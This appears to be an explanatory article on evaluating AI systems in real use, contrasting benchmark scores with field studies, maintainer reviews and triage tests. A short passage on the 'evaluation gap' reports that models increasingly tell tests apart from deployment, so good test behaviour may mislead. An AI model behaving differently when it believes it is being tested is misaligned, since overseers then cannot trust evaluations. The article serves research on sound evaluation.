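# Ecosystem-Level Testing of AI Systems: From Benchmark Scores to Real Use

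## What it means to test an AI system in real use

Ecosystem-level testing means testing an AI system together with its users, the work they use it for and its surroundings. Most published tests of AI report only the system's average score on a benchmark, which is a fixed list of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Ecosystem-level testing examines whether people who have the system are better off, in the places where they live and work, than they would have been without it.

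Suppose a woman with coeliac disease, who cannot eat gluten, uses a meal-planning app to plan a barbecue for eight. The AI model is the trained program that turns her words into a reply. The AI system is the model plus everything the app's maker put around it, including written instructions, a recipe database, an allergen filter, a memory of earlier chats, and the screen. The system in use also includes the woman, what she remembers to mention, whether she reads the ingredients to the end, and what the shop has in stock. A fault can enter at any of these levels. The model may produce a correct warning that soy sauce usually contains wheat, but the app may cut the warning to fit a small screen, or the woman may scroll past it.

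The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, separates model from system in the same way. It also calls much of what lies beyond the system the "deployment environment", which covers the use case and its technical and institutional context.

"Ecosystem-level testing" is not a settled term, and most of the work goes by other names. Bengio and colleagues use the term "field-testing". NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, launched a programme called ARIA in 2024 to advance "sociotechnical testing and evaluation", which treats people and technology as a single object of study. Two frameworks from Virginia State University, presented in *CIRCLE* (2026) and *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), use the term "real-world" evaluation. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues contrast "in-the-wild"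 with "in-the-lab" evaluation in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025).

Sources do not use these terms in exactly the same way. For Bengio and colleagues, a field test happens in a real operational environment, while NIST (2025), in its account of the ARIA pilot, requires only a realistic setting. In the broad sense, a field test is any test in which people use a system for ordinary purposes under realistic or real conditions. "Ecosystem" also has a second meaning: several authors use "evaluation ecosystem" to mean the laboratories, agencies and tools that do the testing. As late as August 2026, with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST was still asking the public how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

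### Two quantities

Underneath the vocabulary there is a difference that fits into two formulas. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) breaks a benchmark into three steps: select the items, score the answer to each, and aggregate the scores, usually by taking their mean. For a system f, items x₁ to xₙ with reference answers y₁ to yₙ, and a scoring rule s, the result is

$$B(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

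If s gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, B is the share of right answers.

Evaluators usually want to know how a system would do on new questions of the same kind. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, calls performance on the fixed list of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The simple average can estimate either, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a different average. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for the list but not for the population. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), generalizing from the list to the population requires that the evaluation data be independent of the model, which rules out training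 on them, and that the items be independent draws from one distribution. Even when both conditions hold, B describes answers to questions and contains no term for a user.

A field study with a comparison estimates something else:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(1)-Y(0)\mid \text{users } U,\ \text{setting } C\,]$$

Y is a result that somebody cares about. Y(1) is its value for a person or case when the system is available, and Y(0) is its value for the same person or case when it is not. 𝔼 is the average over the users U in the setting C. Nobody can observe both values for one person at one time, so researchers need a control group of comparable people or sites that work without the system. They then take the difference between the average results with and without the system.

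A headline can easily omit the conditions that a result depends on. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises against claiming only that AI causes an improvement, and recommends stating the exact treatment, the quantity estimated and the study period. A study also needs to define "without the system". In what Bengio and colleagues call an uplift study, the baseline might be people with internet access but no AI, which is harder to improve on than a baseline of people with neither.

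A high B does not determine Δ, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the meal planner produces a gluten-free menu for 95 of 100 benchmark requests, and its users cook whatever it proposes. A cook who has lived with coeliac disease for ten years plans a gluten-free menu 98 times in 100 on her own, so for cooks like her Δ is −3 percentage points. For a newly diagnosed cook who succeeds 70 times in 100 on her own, Δ is +25 points. B is the same for both because it does not measure Y(0).

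How people use the planner affects the result just as much. If the experienced cook treats the menu as a draft and catches four errors in five, her success rate rises to 99 in 100, and her loss of 3 points becomes a gain of 1. If the new cook forgets to mention gluten in a third of her chats, and only 40 in 100 of the planner's menus in those chats are safe, her success rate drops to about 77 in 100 and she loses most of her gain. A system with a mediocre score can therefore still benefit users if they start with a low success rate or easily spot bad answers.

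B has advantages too. Jabbour and colleagues credit benchmarks with allowing consistent, reproducible comparisons between models and with steering researchers towards the hardest problems in a field. An estimate of Δ, by contrast, applies to one version of a system, one group and one period, and it may be out of date by the time it is published. How closely B tracks Δ for a given kind of work has to be measured, because the formulas don't determine it.

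### Validity, process and outcome

Both quantities can be precise and still mislead, and researchers classify the ways this happens as problems of validity. A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers claim it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the idea to psychological testing, which targets things nobody can verify directly, such as personality.

Jabbour and colleagues point out that people take medical board exams at the end of medical school, so a pass implies training that the exam doesn't check. A model's pass doesn't imply that training. Consistent scores don't help much either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can return the same score every time while covering too little of what it is meant to measure.

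Measures can also be unreliable in field studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that a measure may be valid in one arm of a trial but not in the other. For example, graders who treat polished prose as a sign of careful thought will misjudge the group that used AI to polish its writing.

A test has ecological validity if its conditions resemble the conditions of use, and external validity if its results hold for other groups or places. *Measuring what Matters* treats ecological validity as one aspect of construct validity, but the distinction is useful because a study can have any one of these properties without the others. A study that observes experienced cooks in their own kitchens has ecological validity, but may reveal little about teenagers or another country's food. A scripted task that gives the same result in twenty countries may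 still not resemble real cooking. For trials, the 2026 guidelines cite differences in oversight, incentives and risk as reasons not to apply a finding from one workplace to another without more evidence.

The choice of Y matters as much as the choice of setting. Y can be a process measure of how people did the work, such as the number of errors in a patient's record, or an outcome measure of what the work achieved, such as whether the patient recovered. Jabbour and colleagues give the example of diagnosis, where an evaluator could measure the risk that patients return to hospital as well as accuracy.

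*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between first-order effects, which are a system's immediate outputs, and second-order effects, which are the longer-term consequences of its use. Process measures can be collected quickly and in large numbers. Outcomes tend to be slow and are sometimes rare, and they depend on much besides the AI, so a study that relies on them needs more people or more time. Many studies compromise by measuring something in between. In the ARIA pilot, for example, NIST asked testers how likely they were to cook the meal the application had recommended, which measures their intention rather than whether they cooked it.

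Medicine distinguishes between a treatment's efficacy and its effectiveness. Efficacy is how well it works under ideal conditions, with selected patients, trained staff and checks that everyone takes the tablets. Effectiveness is how well it works in ordinary practice, where patients have other illnesses and miss doses.

The distinction carries over to AI fairly directly. An experiment that trains volunteers, gives them a task suited to the tool and tells them to use it measures efficacy. An experiment that offers the tool to a whole department and counts everyone, including those who never open it, comes closer to measuring effectiveness. Both estimate Δ, but for different users and settings. The 2026 guidelines separate the average change caused by assignment to AI from the effect on people who received and used it. If half the staff use a tool and gain 10 points each, and nobody else's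 work changes, the average gain across all staff is 5 points. A benchmark comes before either kind of study, roughly as laboratory work comes before a clinical trial.

### The range of methods

The methods run from scripts to years of observation. Broadly, each step towards real use buys realism with money, time and control over conditions.

| Method | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
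| Scripted test or benchmark | Identical inputs for every system, so exact comparison | Mostly computing time; no users |
| Red teaming (people try to make the system fail) | Failures that no script foresaw | Skilled testers; little information about how often ordinary users meet the failure |
| Simulated users (a language model plays the person) | Long conversations in large numbers | Little money; results depend on how closely the simulation resembles people |
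| Field test in a test environment | Real people's wording, goals and reactions | Recruitment, ethical review, repeated sessions |
| Randomised trial in a working organisation | A control group, and so an estimate of Δ | Months of work and a willing employer or hospital |
| Tests at new sites | Evidence on external validity | Partners and data at every site |
| Tests of several systems together | Failures that arise between systems or that all of them share | Access to many systems; results that are hard to trace to one cause |
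| Shadow run (live cases, output without effect) | Real inputs at low risk | Integration with live work; no view of how people would act on the output |
| Staged release and monitoring | Rare, slow and unforeseen harms | Permanent staff and reporting channels; some users meet the harm first |

Even benchmarks, a relatively cheap way to test AI systems, have become expensive to run. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, report that one run of HELM, a large benchmark suite, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on A100 chips for the open ones. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop within hours.

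Field testing, as Schwartz and colleagues describe it, requires hundreds or even thousands of people, sessions spread over days or weeks, random assignment, and the protections required for human-subjects research. Besides being realistic, it has the technical advantage of being harder to train for. Developers can train a model on a published list of questions, deliberately or by accident, but they can hardly anticipate what thousands of strangers will type.

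The ARIA pilot tested applications, including a meal planner, with scripted prompts, red teaming and field testing. For the meal planner, the script had eight fixed prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations for a vegetarian, a nut allergy, a coeliac guest and a $50 budget. Red teamers tried to get forbidden ingredients into the recipes. Field testers planned a meal around their own restrictions and chatted with the planner until they felt they had what they needed.

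Annotators then labelled the dialogues, and NIST turned the labels into scores from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. The meal planner scored 6.30 on the script, 3.74 under red teaming and 3.56 in the field. A travel planner scored 0.72, 3.52 and 3.06. The script therefore made the meal planner look riskier than it did with ordinary users, and the travel planner safer. The size of these differences means little, because the pilot was small and the scores for each method are based on only partly overlapping items. Questionnaires from the meal planner's field testers also yielded a lower score than the annotators' labels did for the same field test, 2.03 compared with 3.56.

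Monitoring, the last stage in the table, detects problems that no earlier stage could. Weidinger and colleagues give vaccines as an example. A US database of reported side effects helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and the finding led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for the group most affected, males aged 12 to 17.

### The gap between tests before release and behaviour in use

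Weidinger and colleagues argue that static benchmarks are a poor guide to how generative AI performs once people use it. Yet companies cite these benchmarks when they release and market models, and public bodies rely on them in procurement and policy. Weidinger and colleagues want each question answered at the level where it arises. For example, researchers can check a model's output for factual accuracy, but they need studies with people to learn whether anyone believes a false statement, and studies of the surrounding systems to learn how it spreads.

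They also want findings from real use to inform early tests. If monitoring showed that generated code worked but that users often misunderstood and misapplied it, developers could add a legibility test to their benchmarks. They also concede that generative systems are open-ended by design, so nobody can test every use. They suggest starting with high-risk fields such as medicine and law, or with the most vulnerable groups, and admit that this choice is a value judgement.

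Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. They attribute it to benchmarks that do not measure the capability they are named for, scores that do not reflect the variety of users and consequences, and failures that testers do not foresee. They add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment, and when they can, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it appears. Their evidence ends in late 2025, and newer models have surpassed some of the capability limits they list. But the gap comes mostly from how people test models, and a more capable model does not fix that. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate the gap's overall size.

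Few studies test AI systems in real use. Weidinger and colleagues cite a review which found that, as of December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of interaction between people and the system, and fewer than 10% considered the broader context. Newer work looks similar in at least one area, AI agents for social good. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026), a review of papers in that area, counted 36 conceptual studies, 30 simulations, 12 offline benchmarks, 11 user studies and 5 field studies.

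## What a benchmark score leaves out and what it still predicts

Benchmark makers have to simplify to get a single number, and each simplification removes something that matters in use. SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited test of AI coding, is a useful example because researchers have compared its scores with human judgement.

Each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified began as an issue (a bug report or a request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and a programmer later fixed it. An AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps by itself, receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, then writes a change to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the change is checked with hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others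 already passed and should still pass. The agent solves the problem only if every test passes.

Such a benchmark can include only tasks that a computer can score. An issue is usable only if it comes with tests, which excludes most vague requests and jobs such as improving the documentation. Averaging the results loses more information, because a score of 70% could come from a system that fails at random or from one that nearly always fails at a particular kind of work.

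In an ordinary project, a contributor can ask the person who reported an issue to clarify it, and can revise the change when colleagues object. The agent in the benchmark can do neither, because it gets only the fixed text of the issue and one attempt. Automatic scoring also relies on tests, which can show that a function returns the right value, but not that another programmer could read the code or that it follows the project's conventions.

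A benchmark score also involves no comparison with people working without the system. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, consider this the central omission. They define the utility of a system as a change in what a person can do:

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

C is a list of measurements, such as the quality of a user's decisions and how much the user remembers later. Evaluators set C_before to the user's unaided ability at the same moment when measuring help with today's task, and to the user's ability before ever using the system when measuring lasting change. The lasting change can be negative, for example if a student finishes exercises faster with a chatbot but learns less from them. With this definition, unlike Δ, evaluators can track several results separately over time. But students usually improve over a term anyway, so evaluators need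 a control group before they can attribute a change from earlier ability to the system.

Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which systems did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. In one, a sepsis warning model from the hospital software company Epic missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients, despite strong internal validation results. Mondal and Bhardwaj attribute the cases to proxy measures, one-time results that evaluators mistake for lasting ability, and averages that hide failures in particular groups. Because the collection includes only disappointments, it shows how a good score can mislead but not how often it does.

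### Code that passes the tests but not the review

In its 2025 *Research Update*, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made a small first attempt to quantify what automatic scoring misses. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects and passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of the changes and found none that a project could have accepted as it stood. Each had at least three kinds of fault. The four that passed all the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had poor documentation.

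METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a change that had passed the tests, whereas the original programmers took an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks from scratch. If the estimate is right, the agent sometimes produced a useful first draft. The tests scored that draft as a complete success and the reviewers judged it a failure, so neither result reflects its value to a programmer very well.

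In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger study, this time with project maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project. Four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Most of these changes had already passed the hidden tests, and in its main analysis METR counted every change that failed the tests as a rejection.

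METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change, and asked them to review it as they normally would, with two exceptions. They could not run the project's automatic checks, because the code was an old version. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI models.

Maintainers disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own past decisions, so the study needed a yardstick. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them the second time. They rated these changes as about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, which suggests that they mostly disagreed about finishing touches. METR then divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted a model's changes for 34% of the problems, for example, the adjusted rate would be

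$$\frac{34\%}{68\%}=50\%$$

Test scores need no such adjustment, because all the human-written changes pass the tests. After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 35 points. These gaps imply that the AI models passed the tests on a little under 60% of problems, and that maintainers accepted their changes on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

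The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Sampling error alone puts the true figure anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so a raw rate of 34% could adjust to anything from 42% to 62%. METR left this uncertainty out of its error margins. It also acknowledges that maintainers might have recognised changes that were already part of their project, which would make 68% too high and the adjusted gap too large. Still, a gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

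The maintainers often rejected changes because the code was wordy or ignored the project's standards. Some changes fixed the issue but broke something else, and some did not properly fix the issue even though they passed every test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without properly fixing the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many problems moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

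The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no chance to revise, whereas human contributors usually respond to comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and it does not conclude that the models are unable to write acceptable code. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the models, and its newest model dates from 2025, so its percentages don't describe the systems of late 2026. METR also found weak signs that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. That difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that had led the field at release. The evidence for a gap is good, but there is little evidence on whether it was growing. METR suggests that the gap makes it slightly less surprising that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools in its early 2025 trial.

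### Tests that fail good answers

METR assumed in its calculation that any change that failed the tests was not a valid fix. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing changes on 27 problems, and they found that the tests had rejected a valid fix on only one problem. OpenAI had published a less reassuring audit two weeks earlier.

OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the benchmark's other problems.

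Many of these tests checked for details that the problem descriptions didn't mention. One issue was a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another problem, the tests covered three bugs that the original programmer had fixed together, but the benchmark's description mentioned only one.

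These findings can be consistent with METR's. OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a valid fix, among those a strong model kept failing, while METR counted valid fixes that the tests did reject. The same problem can easily have both a bad test and a bad answer. But 27 problems are too few to rule out that METR's assumption lowered the AI models' scores by several points.

AI models also scored higher on the benchmark because they had seen some of its public problems and solutions in training. OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or details of problem descriptions word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter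 from a later version of the software.

OpenAI therefore recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human checks found 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, while a panel of engineers found 34.1%. This time the faults clearly included both tests that were too strict and tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and the automated review put the figure at 4.1%.

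The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If some 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that scores 80% must have passed many of the broken ones too. Weak tests may account for some of these passes, and copying for others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The errors don't cancel out exactly, and nobody can tell from the score alone which kind dominates.

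### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Answer formats can distort a score even when the scoring rule is correct. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for medical questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested how well it judges the urgency of a case (triage). They collected 960 answers to 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variants. In 52% of emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. In 65% of non-urgent cases, it recommended more urgent care than needed, according to a summary by the American Academy of Family Physicians, *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

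In the published *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's reviewers called the design and analysis rigorous. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked whether the test resembled the way people use a chatbot. The test's prompts required an answer of one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). They also instructed the system to use only the information in the message, ask no questions and state its confidence as a number.

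The 52% is also based on only four case descriptions, two of worsening asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Each had 16 variants, which gave 64 answers in total. Of these, 33 were not urgent enough, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma. In Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, Ramaswamy said that the system did well in textbook emergencies such as stroke but struggled with subtler ones.

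Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran two studies on general-purpose AI models. For the first, they had language models write 17 similar cases under a doctor's direction. Five AI models chose the right urgency 63.6% of the time under exam conditions and 70.1% when the message read like a patient's and they could answer freely. In one asthma case where the models had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 gave the right answer in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended emergency care all 25 times. Two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats.

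The second, more careful study used Ramaswamy and colleagues' 60 cases and changed the wording and the answer format separately. This time, free answers did slightly worse.

| Wording and answer format | Right urgency, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, original letter format | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
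| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Much of the difference seems to arise when a judge has to convert a free-text answer into a letter. Two language models acted as judges, and they disagreed on 11.5% of the answers to the patient-style messages. A typical answer to the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results told the patient to check blood sugar and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The judges scored this as C, a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. Every free-text miss among the patient-style emergency messages was a C. In 34 of the 48 answers to these emergency messages, and in about 60% of the free-text answers to patient-style messages across all 60 cases, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had yet to check or report.

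In an earlier version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues attributed poor scores to the format rather than the models' ability. In the latest version, they claim only that measured accuracy depends on the format, because the models answered anew in each format and the advice itself may have changed along with its score. They also didn't test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region, so their results can't rule out a problem with it. One asthma case, described by symptoms alone, scored badly in every format, and ChatGPT Health rated it C instead of D, the answer scored as correct, in 15 of 16 variants. But the doctor who audited the scoring doubted that D was the right answer to the asthma cases.

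The 52% figure comes from four cases under exam rules, and the 17% figure comes from the same cases with different models, so neither estimates how often patients get dangerous advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test with scripted replies, so that a model can ask questions before anyone scores its advice. To learn what patients do with the advice, researchers need real people, as in an Oxford study of medical chatbots.

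### Benchmarks that come closer to work

Some newer benchmarks fix specific omissions. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark was released. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

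That is a very large change in 13 months, and evidence that AI models are improving at more than exam questions. The index also includes a human comparison, which SWE-bench lacks, but it compares an agent working alone with a professional working alone. It doesn't measure what happens when a freelancer corrects a draft written by the agent, which might produce better work than either alone or might lose the freelancer time on a bad draft.

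*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, tests how reliably AI models answer 544 questions that are easy for people. The researchers built these from questions that some AI model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when a model had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

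Some arithmetic helps to interpret the drop. If a model failed on the same 3% of questions every time, repeating them would leave its score at 97%. If it failed at random, its chance of getting the same question right k times in a row would be

$$0.97^{k}$$

which is about 86% for five tries. Kelly and colleagues' variants may also differ in difficulty, so this is only an illustration. But a fall of this size suggests that many errors are scattered, which makes them harder for users to anticipate. Someone who knows that a system cannot read clocks can avoid asking it the time.

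Other benchmarks try to improve the scoring. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 new tasks that engineers wrote across 87 open-source projects. Before using a task, the benchmark's makers check that the reference solution scores 1 and that the untouched code scores 0. Nearly half of the tasks also come with alternative, lazy and adversarial solutions, which the scoring has to classify correctly. This guards against both faults that OpenAI found. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs.

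Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin, went further towards METR's standard. For Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers spent about 40 hours on each task and wrote down what would make a change acceptable in their own project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a submission gets a weighted score for meeting these criteria, and zero if it fails any criterion that would block acceptance. This makes the maintainers' judgement part of a test that others can easily rerun. But the maintainers wrote the criteria in advance to judge a single attempt, and the criteria can't cover a fault that no maintainer thought of.

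### The case for benchmarks

The most obvious argument for benchmarks is their lower cost. METR needed four paid maintainers to review 296 changes once. Pigott scored 3,495 runs of seven AI models and can score the next model on the same tasks without recruiting anyone. A developer checking whether yesterday's adjustment broke something can't wait for a field study. Benchmarks also give every model the same tasks, which field studies rarely do.

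In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most criticisms of benchmarks and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". They still drove progress for decades, and he suggests that their rankings explain why. In the 2010s, researchers competed on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The models' exact accuracy did not carry over to other collections, even similar ones, but their order largely did. When researchers trained the main models of that period from scratch on ImageNot, a noisy collection that they had made as different from ImageNet as possible, the ranking was the same.

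If this held for today's AI systems, many of the faults above would matter less. A test that was too strict would lower every system's score, but a buyer could still pick the best one. Hardt thinks it no longer holds reliably, for two reasons. Language models train on unknown parts of the internet, so one may beat a better model because its training data included more material like the test. Modern benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, which makes them behave like elections with many voters, so adding a weak model can change the order of the strong ones. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* summed up his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

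One remedy for unequal preparation is to give every model the same practice before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models ranked differently on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, and that the rankings agreed much better after each model had practised on the task. This helps researchers compare the models' underlying ability, but it is less useful to a hospital or a software company, which will use a model with whatever preparation it already has.

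Researchers often measure the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when half of the pairs have changed order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) applied it to rankings of models that turn text into numbers for search and comparison. When the test material was reworded, translated or lengthened, the average τ between the new and original rankings was 0.555 in English, so roughly 22% of the pairs had swapped places. Across several languages it was 0.761. Rankings from repeated runs of the same kind of rewording agreed better with each other than with the original ranking, so chance was not the main cause of the changes.

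Coding benchmarks show a similar pattern. When Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced version 1.1 with larger tasks and stricter criteria, all six models in its comparison scored lower. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and Muse Wonder 1.0 fell from 47.0% to 24.3%. Five of the six kept their relative order, but SWE-2 dropped from third place to last, giving a τ of 0.6. Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder were within 0.6 points of one another on version 1.1, so luck may have helped preserve their order. The top two models kept their places, and they are also close together on ExpertCrowd-SWE and the *Remote Labor Index*.

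A single ranking can also hide the fact that different models suit different users. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) found that comparisons between pairs of models became much more one-sided when researchers grouped them by language and task than when they grouped them at random or by hour. The top-ranked model overall may therefore be a poor choice for someone who writes in Romanian or needs technical accuracy in Turkish.

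All of these studies compare one benchmark with another. METR's data provide a rough check of whether a benchmark's ranking of models matches maintainers' decisions. METR estimated how long a task could take a person before a model's chance of success fell to 50%. Judged by the hidden tests, this was 4 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 31 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 35 for Claude Opus 4, 39 for GPT-5 and 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Judged by the maintainers' decisions, it was 2, 6, 4, 2 and 8 minutes, in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on both measures, but GPT-5 fell from second place to a tie for last. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, and the middle of the order could easily change with more data. In this small sample, a buyer who chose the top scorer would have chosen well, but one who chose the runner-up to save money might have got code that maintainers accepted no more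 often than a much older model's.

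## Building a test setting that resembles real use

A school district choosing a chatbot can't learn from a leaderboard whether teachers will stop checking the quizzes it writes. Giving the chatbot to every teacher and waiting would expose pupils to its mistakes, and nobody could tell which of the year's many changes had caused the results. A staged test is a compromise in which people use the system for tasks like those they normally do, while evaluators control who takes part, which version they use and what happens to the output.

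### Choosing what to measure

*CIRCLE* uses the classroom chatbot as its running example. The name stands for the six stages of an evaluation: Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn and Extend. Each stage produces a document that the evaluators use in the next.

In the Contextualize stage, evaluators ask school leaders, teachers and the community what they hope for and fear from the chatbot before choosing any dataset or metric. In the example, people worry about over-reliance, meaning that teachers and students might let the chatbot make decisions they should make themselves.

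In the Identify stage, evaluators choose observable behaviors that could indicate over-reliance, such as teachers checking less of the chatbot's material. They then design tasks that show whether teachers check it, and decide whether they need a comparison group.

In the Represent stage, the evaluators run the trial. They recruit teachers from different schools, with varying seniority and experience of AI, and train them to use the chatbot safely. They also record every departure from the plan, such as recruiting too few teachers.

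In the Compare stage, evaluators count how often teachers review a generated quiz against the required learning outcomes, and compare this with the students' quiz results, the chat transcripts and automated runs of the same tasks. In the Learn stage, they discuss the results with participants and write them up for decision-makers. The Extend stage consists of monitoring after the decision, from the individual student up to the whole district.

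The classroom trial is hypothetical, so it can't show that the six stages lead to better decisions than a simpler procedure would. It does show how much depends on the Identify stage. Suppose teachers review 90% of the chatbot's quizzes in September and 60% in December. They may have become careless, or they may have learned that the spelling quizzes are always fine but the history quizzes need checking.

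Evaluators could separate these explanations by planting errors in quizzes that no student will take:

$$\text{over-reliance rate}=\frac{\text{faulty quizzes approved unchanged}}{\text{all faulty quizzes received}}$$

A teacher who approves three of five faulty chatbot-written quizzes has an approval rate of 60%. Teachers also miss errors in quizzes written by colleagues, so the test should measure that rate for comparison. If teachers approve 55% of their colleagues' faulty quizzes, the chatbot accounts for little of the problem.

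Recruitment raises a statistical difficulty. People who volunteer to test a chatbot tend to like chatbots, so *CIRCLE* suggests recruiting extra people who don't use AI, and then giving their answers more weight. Doing both can overcorrect. In ordinary survey practice, the weight of each person in a group is

$$w=\frac{\text{group's share of the population}}{\text{group's share of the sample}}$$

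If 40% of a district's teachers don't use AI but 20% of the participants are non-users, each non-user should get a weight of 2. If extra recruitment brings non-users up to 50% of the participants, the weight should be 0.8.

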